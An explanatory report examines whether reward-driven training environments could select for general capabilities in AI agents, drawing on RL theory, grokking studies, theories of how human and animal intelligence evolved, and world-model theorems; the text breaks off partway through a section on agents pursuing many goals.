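# How selection pressure in training environments could produce general capabilities in AI agents

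## How a training environment selects for abilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers have used this method to produce programs that play Go, control robots and write software. They choose what earns a score, but they do not directly choose which abilities the program develops. For example, a program that scores only for winning at chess may learn to plan ahead or to rely on a huge stock of remembered patterns, because a win earns the same score either way.

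Training can therefore produce abilities that nobody designed, and it is an open question how broad those abilities could be. The question is especially relevant to environments in which an agent gains by *reshaping* its surroundings, which means making lasting changes that alter later options, as a beaver does when it builds a dam. One argument is that such environments make so many different demands that training in them would favour broad abilities over a collection of tricks. This argument uses ideas from evolutionary biology and depends on some details of how training works.

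### Agents, rewards and updates

The *agent* is the program that makes decisions. The *environment* is everything the agent observes and acts on during training, together with the rules by which it changes. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and usually a *reward*, which is just a number. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, which Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, write as

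J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number no greater than 1, discounts rewards that arrive late. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Building something that pays off later can still be worth it, but the later payoff has to be larger.

A current example is a language model that learns to repair software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe environments that contain a code repository with a failing test. The model edits the code, and an automatic grader runs the tests. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. A simple version of the update adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these gaps, making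 the actions in the two successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the six failures slightly less likely. The model then tries again. If all eight attempts fail, every gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

### The comparison with evolution

*Selection pressure* is the tendency of a process like this to keep whatever raises reward or, in biology, reproduction. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* states that evolution needs replication, heritable variation and differences in fitness. The paper describes Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Reinforcement learning has counterparts to these requirements. The policy varies its actions, some actions score better, and the update makes those more common.

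The likeness extends to the equations. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses an agent that chooses repeatedly among a few actions with random payoffs. If the policy takes action a with probability πₐ, and its mean reward is rₐ, the main term in the average change of πₐ is

α πₐ (rₐ − Σᵦ rᵦ πᵦ)

where α sets the size of the updates. An action gains probability when it beats the current average. Biologists know the same expression as the replicator equation, with πₐ as a type's share of the population and rₐ as its fitness. A smaller term, which the paper labels mutation, pushes the policy away from always making the same choice. The factor πₐ matters a good deal. Through the main term, an action that the policy takes once in a thousand tries gains ground five hundred times more slowly than an equally good action that it takes half the time, and an action it never takes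 gains nothing.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) study an evolutionary procedure that adds small random changes to all the weights of one network. It always keeps a change that lowers the error, and keeps a harmful one only with some probability. They prove that, as the changes become very small, this procedure amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which moves every weight in the direction that reduces error fastest. The proof does not cover schemes with communicating populations or with mutations that alter the network's wiring, which natural evolution more closely resembles. In *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, Frank (2025) writes natural selection and most learning algorithms as special cases of one formula. But he does this by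 partitioning change in a common notation, and two processes that share a formula can still produce very different things.

Training by gradient descent also differs from evolution. Gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports that some mutations in Avida have no effect, most of the others harm or kill the organism, and only occasionally does one help. An engineer specifies the reward, while fitness arises from competition for resources. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as working across generations to shape what an animal finds pleasant or painful, and learning as working within one lifetime to get more pleasure and less pain. On that view, a training reward is more like pleasure than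 fitness. A network also carries its weights from one update to the next, including everything it has learned so far, while a newborn animal inherits its parents' genes but none of what their brains learned.

### General capability and narrow skill

In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted a system that does well in a narrow domain by memorising rules of thumb with one that must get "more out of less" because its tasks are too varied or too long, or its data too scarce. Ngo conceded that nobody has a precise theory of general intelligence. Jiang and colleagues offer a more modest measure, which compares two models on a fixed set of tasks. One model is more general than the other if it passes a threshold on more of the tasks and does at least as well on the remaining tasks that the other passes.

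*General capability* here means ability that carries over to tasks unlike those the agent trained on, as measured by performance on them. This definition excludes separately memorised tricks, whereas by the previous standard a model with a thousand of them is more general than a model with ten. A *narrow skill* works only on the trained task or close variants of it. *Transfer* is the effect that training on one task has on performance or learning speed in another. It can be negative, as when practice at one task makes an agent worse at another.

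### The argument from limited capacity

With these terms the argument for general capability runs as follows.

1. The environment makes many different demands on the agent.
2. The policy has limited capacity, so it cannot hold a separate skill for every demand.
3. Some general procedure serves many of the demands and takes up less capacity than the separate skills would.
4. A policy that uses the procedure therefore earns more reward, and selection favours it.

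An invented example shows how this is meant to work. Suppose a narrow skill takes 1 unit of capacity per task, and a general procedure takes 50 units to build plus 0.1 per task for the details. The general procedure uses less capacity for n tasks when 50 + 0.1n < n, which is true for 56 or more tasks.

| Number of tasks | Cost of narrow skills | Cost of the general procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
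| 10 | 10 | 51 |
| 56 | 56 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 |

Suppose a policy has 100 units of capacity and its environment has 1,000 tasks. Learning a separate skill for each task, at one unit per skill, would cover 100 tasks. A general procedure that takes 50 units would leave 50 for task details, enough for 500 tasks at a tenth of a unit each. If every task gives the same reward, the general policy earns five times as much. With 2,000 units, either approach can cover all 1,000 tasks, so reward alone doesn't favor one over the other.

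An early version of the argument, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), treats training effort as the scarce resource. Training has an amount of effort P to spend on an environment with N situations, each of which requires its own behaviour. Tuning behaviour directly spreads the effort over all N. Building an agent that can search for a good action avoids this, because the agent can point its whole search at whichever situation it is in. If x is the amount of searching the agent does on the spot, and f(x) is the training effort it takes to produce such an agent, each situation benefits by

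(P − f(x))/N + x

For a smooth f whose slope increases, this is largest where f′(x) = N, as long as P does not run out first. Improving the search is worthwhile until one more unit of search takes N units of effort, so more varied environments justify more search. The paper presents this as a toy model. It assumes that the effort needed to learn to search hardly depends on N and that training will select the best x. The paper gives tic-tac-toe as a case where the model does not apply, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

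### What small networks do

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) measured something close to the point at which a general solution needs less capacity than memorising, although in networks that predict answers rather than agents that act. The researchers trained small networks on addition modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. Such networks often "grok": they first memorise the training examples and fail on all others, then much later get the others right too. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which has roughly the effect of discouraging networks from using capacity even when they have plenty. Memorising needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but the general solution did not. There should therefore be a critical number of examples above which the general solution needs smaller weights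 than memorising. To test this, the researchers took networks that had already generalised and continued training them on small subsets of the same data. Below a certain subset size, the networks lost the general solution, and their accuracy on the other examples fell to nearly zero.

This is good evidence for the third step of the argument in one simple setting. Varma and colleagues point out that grokking also happens without weight decay, which their account does not explain, and that it relies on there being no solution in between the memorising one and the general one.

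The second step, limited capacity, is less certain. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models of the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and found that models memorise until they are full and only then begin to generalise, which is consistent with the argument. But Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found small networks that generalised straight away despite having ample room to memorise a table of modular division. They explain this by comparing how fast a network memorises with how fast it learns the general solution. On their fitted curve, memorising takes about 15 passes through the data when the data would fill 2% of a network's capacity, and about 3,100 passes when they would fill half. A network that is nearly full memorises so slowly that it can learn the general solution first.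 The network size at which the two speeds are equal tracks the size at which delayed generalisation begins, with a consistent offset. So capacity matters partly because it affects learning speed, even well before the network is full.

Task variety has a similarly complicated effect. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on sequences from K different random processes. A network could memorise all K and recognise which one it was seeing, or it could learn to estimate the statistics of any process from the sequence itself. When K was below a first threshold, the networks memorised. Between that threshold and a second, higher one, they generalised at first, because the general mechanism formed faster, but switched to memorising with enough further training. Above the second threshold, the general solution appeared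 to last, which the researchers attribute to a limit on how many processes the network can represent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) casts doubt on that permanence, because in a regression task, networks past the diversity threshold kept drifting towards the memorising solution for as long as training continued.

Adding tasks to a fixed amount of training also leaves less data for each task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the effect of more tasks from the effect of less data per task. When the amount of data per task was held constant, the network continued to retrieve stored tasks at every number of tasks tested, up to 256. In the earlier runs, it had shifted away from stored tasks because the data per task shrank. If that holds more widely, an environment with a thousand tasks and unlimited practice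 at each may exert less pressure towards generality than the table above suggests.

### Payoff and reachability

All of this compares finished solutions, but training has to build a solution through small changes. Suppose training adds one unit at a time to the earlier policy with 100 units of capacity, and keeps only additions that raise the reward. Each narrow skill takes one unit and raises the reward immediately. The first 49 units of the general procedure don't raise it, because an incomplete procedure solves no tasks. Training therefore fills the policy with narrow skills and stops at 100 tasks, although a policy that handles 500 would fit in the same capacity. To reach that policy, training would have to give up 50 working skills before the reward increased. It is also very unlikely to find the whole procedure by chance. If the procedure has 50 parts and each has an even chance of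 coming out right, the odds of getting them all at once are about one in 10¹⁵.

*Payoff* is how much a general agent outperforms narrow ones in a given environment. *Reachability* is whether training can get to the general agent through small improvements. A high payoff does not guarantee reachability, and the four-step argument establishes only the payoff. Ngo made a related point to Filan about dog breeding. The breeders' signal would, in some stylised sense, reward a dog that took over the world, yet breeding does not push dogs' motivations in that direction. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the agent trains on its own experience. Jiang and colleagues warn that behaviour that is only locally optimal can reinforce itself, because the agent stops trying alternatives.

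Now suppose each unit of the unfinished procedure is useful by itself for two tasks. The finished procedure is as useful as before, but each step towards it now improves performance more than adding another narrow skill would, so training reaches it without foresight. People who build environments for language models try to arrange similar intermediate steps. Several of those who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One asked for a "smooth gradient" of difficulty, so that progress on easier tasks brings harder ones within range. Researchers disagree about how often environments offer such a route to general intelligence. Ngo calls the view that many do the *easy paths hypothesis*, and the view that such environments are rare the *hard paths hypothesis*.

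## What the evolution of intelligence in animals and humans suggests

Natural selection has produced at least one species, humans, whose abilities carry over to tasks very different from those its ancestors faced. People can prove theorems and land aircraft, though selection never favored early humans for doing either. People have also reshaped their surroundings more than any other animal, so they are the obvious precedent for the idea that reshaping an environment can select for general capability. But humans are a single case, and researchers still disagree about what caused their general abilities to evolve.

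### Beavers and people

*Niche construction* occurs when organisms change their environment and so change the selection on themselves and their descendants. *An introduction to niche construction theory* gives nests, burrows and the shade of plants as examples, and traces the term to the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee. When the changes last, the next generation inherits altered surroundings as well as genes. Odling-Smee called this *ecological inheritance*. Biologists disagree about whether the idea adds anything to standard evolutionary theory. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, sceptics and an advocate agree that standard theory already recognises that organisms modify their environments, but disagree about whether it explains the results well enough.

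*DNA Dispose, but Subjects Decide. Learning and the Extended Synthesis* describes how beavers gain new resources and shelter from predators by damming streams to form ponds. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) gives beavers as a classic example of animals that then evolved further traits for thriving in the environment they had made. Yet each new dam poses much the same problems as the last, and a beaver can solve them with a specialised repertoire of gnawing, dragging and plugging leaks. The safety of the pond may even reduce the need for intelligence.

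When humans changed their environment, they created further demands on themselves more often than other animals did. Fire lets people cook, which removes some poisons from food, but someone has to gather fuel and keep the fire going. Farmers have to store grain, guard it and agree on who owns which field. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* traces this sequence from hunter-gatherers' modified landscapes to villages and then cities, with tools, language and brain growth feeding back on one another. The paper suggests that this feedback may be why human evolution went so fast. Farming can't have contributed much to brain growth, however, since it is only about twelve thousand years old and human brains had reached their present size long before. People met the demands of farming mostly through what they taught one another.

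Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited cognition and no cultural learning. Humans may differ from beavers more in how quickly they can change what they build. A beaver lineage needs many generations of selection to do this, whereas a person can redesign a trap in an afternoon. When surroundings change this quickly, selection has no time to produce a separate instinct for each new situation, so an ability to learn becomes more valuable.

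Humans can also make their lives steadier by reshaping their surroundings. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) cites an analysis of tool use in traditional societies. Tool use varied with climate and the risk of running out of food among people who gather their food, but with group size among people who produce it. One conjecture is that a large stock of techniques shields people from changes in their environment. Reshaping the environment can therefore remove some demands while adding others, and we can't tell which effect is larger just from knowing that a species does it.

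### Changing conditions and other minds

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe one account of human intelligence, in which an unstable climate could have favoured learning. If conditions never change, selection can make the right behaviour innate. If they vary in ways an animal can recognise, selection can produce several innate behaviours and a rule for switching between them. But if conditions differ noticeably between generations and stay fairly steady within a lifetime, an animal benefits from learning what works now. In a dry period, generalists find other food, while specialists lose the niche that gave them their advantage.

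Natural selection can favour flexibility more strongly than an ordinary training reward does, because gains multiply over generations, while rewards in reinforcement learning normally add up. Suppose an innate habit yields 1 unit of food when the climate suits it and 0.2 units otherwise, while a learner wastes some of its life on mistakes and gets 0.8 in any climate. If the climate suits the habit in a fraction p of generations, the habit yields 0.2 + 0.8p on average. Training on summed rewards would therefore favour the learner only when p is below 0.75. Under natural selection, one bad generation does lasting damage. If offspring are proportional to food and everyone faces the same climate, the habit's typical growth per generation is proportional to 0.2^(1−p), and the learner does better whenever p is below about 0.86.

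The climate account rests largely on timing, since large human brains evolved during the Pleistocene, a period of strong climate fluctuations. Richerson and Boyd object in *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* that its proponents have not specified the hypothesis well. Many other animals lived through those fluctuations without becoming much more intelligent. A related proposal attributes human intelligence to the move from forest to savanna. Against this, *The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues that the gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees is extreme even though their habitats are not extremely different, and that human intelligence far exceeds what a savanna requires.

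According to the Machiavellian-intelligence hypothesis, a social explanation that *Through Time and Across Traits* summarises, the selection pressure for intelligence came from manipulation, alliances and deception within groups. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, explain why this pressure could increase intelligence more than a difficult habitat could. Improving a model of a fixed environment soon brings diminishing returns, and brains use a lot of energy. But if the important part of the environment is other animals with similar brains, each improvement in one animal makes the problem harder for the rest.

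Cooperation may have mattered as much as rivalry. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that early humans foraged in situations like a stag hunt. Two hunters who cooperate can bring down a stag, which is worth more to each than the hare either could catch alone, but a hunter whose partner leaves gets nothing. Hunters don't have to be altruistic to cooperate, but they benefit from knowing who is reliable and from having a reputation for being reliable themselves.

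Comparisons across species support the social accounts only weakly. Pinker cites studies in which more intelligent species tend to have bigger brains, eat more meat, live in larger groups, and have longer childhoods and lives. Diet is an ecological factor and group size a social one, so these correlations fit both kinds of explanation. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, add that group living can reduce the need for cognition as well as increase it, because it removes some sources of uncertainty. For example, an animal with many companions watching for predators has less to work out for itself. Animals also decide whom to associate with, so cognition and group living influence each other. A link between group size and brain size would therefore not show which caused the other.

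### Reasoning and culture

The cognitive-niche account, which Pinker takes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, starts from the fact that almost everything animals eat has evolved defences, such as speed and armour in prey and poisons in plants. These defences change only over generations. A person who can reason about causes can invent a trap, or a way to remove a poison, within a single lifetime, which is too fast for the prey or plant to evolve a new defence. Language makes each discovery more valuable because people can share knowledge without losing it. It also gives people a reason to cooperate, since they can trade what they know. On this account, reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the other two more valuable.

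Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers to show how much knowledge this way of life takes. Men eat more calories than they produce until they are 18, and their output does not peak until 32, well after they reach full strength. He also thinks human ancestors had a head start, with grasping hands, upright walking, a diet that included meat, and life in groups. Hands would have let an ape carry out the changes it imagined making to its surroundings.

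The account is hard to test because only one species has taken this route so far. Pinker concedes that a single example rules out the usual statistics on which traits and environments go together. He proposes looking for signs of selection in genes that affect language and intelligence, and names several candidates. Such signs could show that selection acted on these abilities, but every account in this section predicts that it did, so they wouldn't by themselves distinguish between the accounts.

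Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, object more directly that individual reasoning isn't good enough. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to work out how to live there, but all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived.

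Boyd and colleagues also describe the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who seem to have lost many of their older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. For about forty years they had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered that these things existed but could not work out how to make them. They started using them again at once when migrants from Baffin Island arrived with working examples around 1862. Cases like these fit the *cumulative culture* account, in which people succeed because they copy others well enough for improvements to build up over generations. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, spread over a population and many generations, can produce tools that no single genius could invent. Copying can even work better than thinking for oneself. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, and people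 who prepare it leach and toast it at length to remove amounts too small to taste. Someone who skipped these tedious steps because they seemed unnecessary would notice nothing wrong until much later.

This evidence is strong on how people survive in difficult places and weaker on how they became so good at copying. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that culture came before the human forms of the mental abilities that support it. Most of the abilities once thought unique to people, such as teaching and sharing goals, exist in weaker form in other species, and a foraging life that depended on shared knowledge then selected for stronger versions. But copying only helps a species that already has something worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) models this problem and finds that social learning takes hold only at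 intermediate levels of ability. Animals below that range don't give one another reliable enough cues, and those above it can manage alone. If that is right, a species might need a certain amount of individual intelligence before culture could take hold.

The four accounts can all be partly true, but they have different implications for training. If an unstable climate or social rivalry was the main cause of human intelligence, a suitable environment might produce broad ability in an individual agent. If the main cause was cumulative culture, an agent starting from nothing would lack the accumulated knowledge it needed, as Franklin did, however well its environment rewarded intelligence.

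### From hunting to mathematics

None of this yet explains how humans can prove theorems. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought natural selection couldn't explain this ability. He argued that hunter-gatherers had no use for abstract reasoning, so selection would not have favored it, and he concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution. In the terms of this report, Wallace had noticed an extreme case of transfer.

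Pinker argues that people think about abstract subjects by reusing abilities that evolved for physical and social problems. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred, and that a meeting went from three to four o'clock. He argues that the logic of movement carries over along with the words. If an object moves to a new place, it is there now and was not before, and if a house passes from Michael to Lisa, she likewise owns it now and did not before. A mind that can apply the structure of its reasoning about movement and force to other subjects already has the beginnings of variables and causes. Children make mistakes that suggest they see such parallels for themselves, as when a child asks to have some reading "behind" dinner. In experiments, spatial reasoning also interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession.

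Pinker adds that abstract work doesn't come naturally to people. In most societies they have counted "one, two, many" and estimated the rest, and students still have to unlearn their intuitions about physics. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* goes further and proposes that an ape-like mind needed only small changes in social tolerance, attention, working memory and self-control. Much of the difference in reading or mathematics then comes from the organised learning environments that people build for their children. Wallace's puzzle is easier on this view, because selection only had to produce a mind that could learn mathematics through schooling, which itself took thousands of years to develop.

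### Whether one success means that success was likely

Philosophers and engineers have used human evolution as evidence about AI for decades. The simplest argument is that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce something similar. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument usually relies on the unstated premise that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. In one scenario they describe, small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life reaches that level.

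Observers can't easily tell whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because in either case every species that asks will find that its own ancestors succeeded. This is an *observation selection effect*. Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence appears on half of them if it is easy to evolve but on just one if it is hard. An astronomer who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent life there would have evidence favouring "easy" by 500,000 to 1. But nobody picked Earth at random. Under both hypotheses, any species asking the question was certain to find that it had evolved, so that fact alone doesn't change the odds between them.

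Philosophers dispute this reasoning. Some accept the *Self-Indication Assumption*, which says that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that predict more observers. The easy hypothesis predicts 500,000 times as many intelligent species, which restores its 500,000-to-1 advantage. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching this conclusion almost a priori, with hardly any biology. Under the main alternatives to the assumption, one has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the observers' own success. Shulman and Bostrom did so and found that the data rule out many specific ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but not the general claim that it is.

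Ngo applies the same objection to environments. The human ancestral environment was sufficient for general intelligence, but nobody knows how much of it was necessary. He lists some features that may have helped, including cooked meat, coordinated hunting, large groups, long childhoods, nimble fingers and the detection of people who break norms. If many of these had to occur together, environments that readily lead to general intelligence could be very rare, even though humans evolved in one.

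### Crows, apes and octopuses

Evidence from other animals avoids part of this objection. *Convergent evolution* occurs when separate lineages arrive at similar features. Sharks and dolphins have different ancestors but similar shapes, because both have to swim fast without wasting energy. Kulveit and Hadshar report that eyes may have evolved hundreds of times and multicellular life at least eleven times. They list apes and other primates, corvids (the crow family), cetaceans (whales and dolphins) and elephants as animals in which some form of higher intelligence evolved. These cases are better evidence than the human one, because people would exist to ask the question whether or not crows had evolved intelligence.

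An example of animal intelligence is stronger evidence when the animal is more distantly related to people. Hooves are common, but hoofed animals inherited them from a shared ancestor, so the number of hoofed species is little evidence of how often hooves evolve. Chimpanzee intelligence is similarly weak evidence, because chimpanzees and people share most of their evolutionary history. Crow intelligence is stronger evidence, because the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. Octopus intelligence is stronger evidence still, because the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was probably a small worm-like creature that lived over 500 million years ago. Octopuses have become intelligent enough that Pinker wonders whether flexible arms help a species as hands do.

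Kulveit and Hadshar count the social lives of the animals on their list as evidence for the social hypothesis. But most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two, so they fit neither the social accounts nor the correlation between intelligence and long life. One lineage can't refute a tendency, but octopuses suggest that intelligence can evolve in more than one way.

The repeated evolution of intelligence makes it unlikely that reaching the level of a crow or an octopus takes extraordinary luck, given a simple nervous system to start from. Human-level intelligence might then be a fairly easy further step, or a very hard one, since only one lineage is known to have taken it. The early nervous system that all these animals inherited may also, by luck, have been easy to extend, in which case intelligence would be rare elsewhere even though it evolved repeatedly on Earth. Kulveit and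 Hadshar stress that convergence always depends on conditions like these. For example, invertebrates that live in the same water as sharks and dolphins do not develop the body shape those animals share. Applying this lesson to AI requires knowing whether a trained network meets the conditions under which animals converged on intelligence, and nobody knows what those conditions were.

### Brains at no cost

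Perhaps other animals did not evolve greater intelligence because the disadvantages of bigger brains outweighed the benefits. Brains use a great deal of energy, and large heads make birth dangerous. According to the *expensive tissue hypothesis*, humans could evolve large brains only because better food let them have smaller guts. Shulman and Bostrom add that intelligence can delay maturity, and that in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. A neural network has none of these biological disadvantages, although computing power costs money. If these disadvantages were all that kept other animals from becoming more intelligent, training might produce networks that surpass them.

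Ngo proposed a thought experiment that separates the two explanations. Each member of an animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, with no increase in the brain's size, weight or energy use. The species' body stays fixed while the organisation and content of its brain evolve for about a hundred million years without human interference. If most environments readily lead to general intelligence, many species should reach it. Ngo expects that nearly all would evolve extra narrow skills, but that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some are too solitary to benefit from communication. Others have no limbs that could use complicated tools, or would soon get so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence would help them little.

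These are intuitions, since nobody can run the experiment. Ngo also recognised that the observer-selection problem applies here. Chimpanzees might well succeed, but they share so much with people that their success would be weak evidence about environments in general. Even distant species may share some ancient feature that matters, such as sexual selection. The thought experiment does show that readily available capacity and pressure to use it generally are separate requirements. Removing the penalty for extra neurons may even work against generality, because it would relax the limit on which the argument from limited capacity depends.

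### How training differs from evolution

Quintin Pope thinks people should stop drawing lessons about AI from evolution altogether. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he disputes the claim that AI systems will show a sudden leap in ability as humans did. He attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. Before culture, evolution selected genes that build brains, but what each brain learned was lost when the animal died. At a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

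These figures are rough, and they treat a brain update and a generation of selection as comparable units, although Pope suspects that a brain update accomplishes more. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. AI training has no such gap to close, because a network keeps what it has learned from one update to the next. Pope concludes that human abilities became broad because generations of people widened the range of things to learn, and that evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to suddenly become more general without a similar widening of their training data. He does think AI progress could accelerate in other ways, for instance if AI systems sought out new data themselves.

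Pope's argument weakens the analogy in a second way. Evolution may have had to favour general learning because genes can store so little. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or some 750 megabytes at two bits each. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated for smaller language models, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes, about 600 times as much. Ngo similarly suggested that DNA's limited capacity may have kept animals from getting stuck with narrow skills. If so, large networks lack one of the pressures that made human intelligence general. However, gradient descent can also build learning machinery, as it did in some of Gibson and colleagues' networks.

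Culture makes the comparison more favourable to AI. Human ancestors had to develop language before they could learn from it, and language requires both speakers with something to convey and listeners able to understand them. A language model starts with text that people have already written, so it can draw on much of what cumulative culture produced, including mathematics, without needing an environment that selects for inventing all of it. For the same reason, its success is weaker evidence about whether environments alone can produce such abilities.

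Finally, people choose what training selects for. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the argument that competition will make AI systems selfish by comparing AI development with domestication, in which humans control which animals reproduce. They point out that breeders have produced both gentle dogs and vicious ones, depending on what the breeders wanted. Engineers can also make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, whereas evolution mostly works with small variations within a lineage.

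The same reasoning applies to intelligence, which was never a goal of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that much natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could skip that and set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate the nervous systems in our evolutionary past within one year. The fastest computer at the time managed 10¹⁶. But they could not say whether avoiding evolution's waste would reduce the requirement by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so the estimate is little help in working out how much training is enough.

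Deliberate selection can act only on what is observed, whether that is the traits a breeder can see or an agent's performance on a particular training task. As Ngo pointed out, engineers have no principled way to reward an agent for how it would do on tasks they left out. They have to choose training tasks that an agent can do well only if it has abilities that carry over to other tasks.

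## What an agent must have learned in order to perform well on many tasks

To choose tasks that demand broad abilities, an engineer would need to know what success on a set of tasks proves about the agent. Several theorems show what information an agent must contain if it performs well, whatever its design or training. Most of them concern *world models*, which are information inside an agent sufficient to predict what its actions will do. An agent with a world model could in principle work out how to reach goals it never trained on.

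### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently. In their theorem, a regulator, such as an airport control tower, responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. They call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

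The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only when the outcome stays the same. Keeping only one response per event leaves the outcomes unchanged and produces a fixed rule from events to responses. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and they count its rule as a model of the system.

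The slogan in their title is stronger than this. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called those unnecessarily complex. A more serious problem is that "model" means very little here. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that a regulator's rule may assign the same response to every event. Suppose a water tank stays at the right level in any weather as long as a valve is shut. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut is optimal, and by this definition it is a model of the weather, but nobody could use it to predict rain. Low entropy also isn't the same as success in the ordinary sense, since a heater that holds a room at exactly 50°C has perfectly constant outcomes even though the room is far too hot.

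In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) offer a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. They define a good regulator as an agent that, from suitable starting conditions, stays within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, and the agent updates these beliefs consistently as its sensors respond. But the beliefs may be trivial. The valve's could amount to "the weather might be anything". Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why many simulated creatures and robots can perform tasks with apparently no model. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who decides which states count as acceptable. Because the theorem is so broad, it reveals little about any particular agent, and drawing stronger conclusions requires assuming more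 about what the agent can do.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues assume the agent is competent at many goals. They also assume the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state exactly and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. In this theorem, a world model is a table of estimates of those probabilities.

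The agent receives a goal as well as its observations. The simplest goals specify states to reach or actions to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are ordered sequences of these simple goals, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to judge which alternative is more likely to work.

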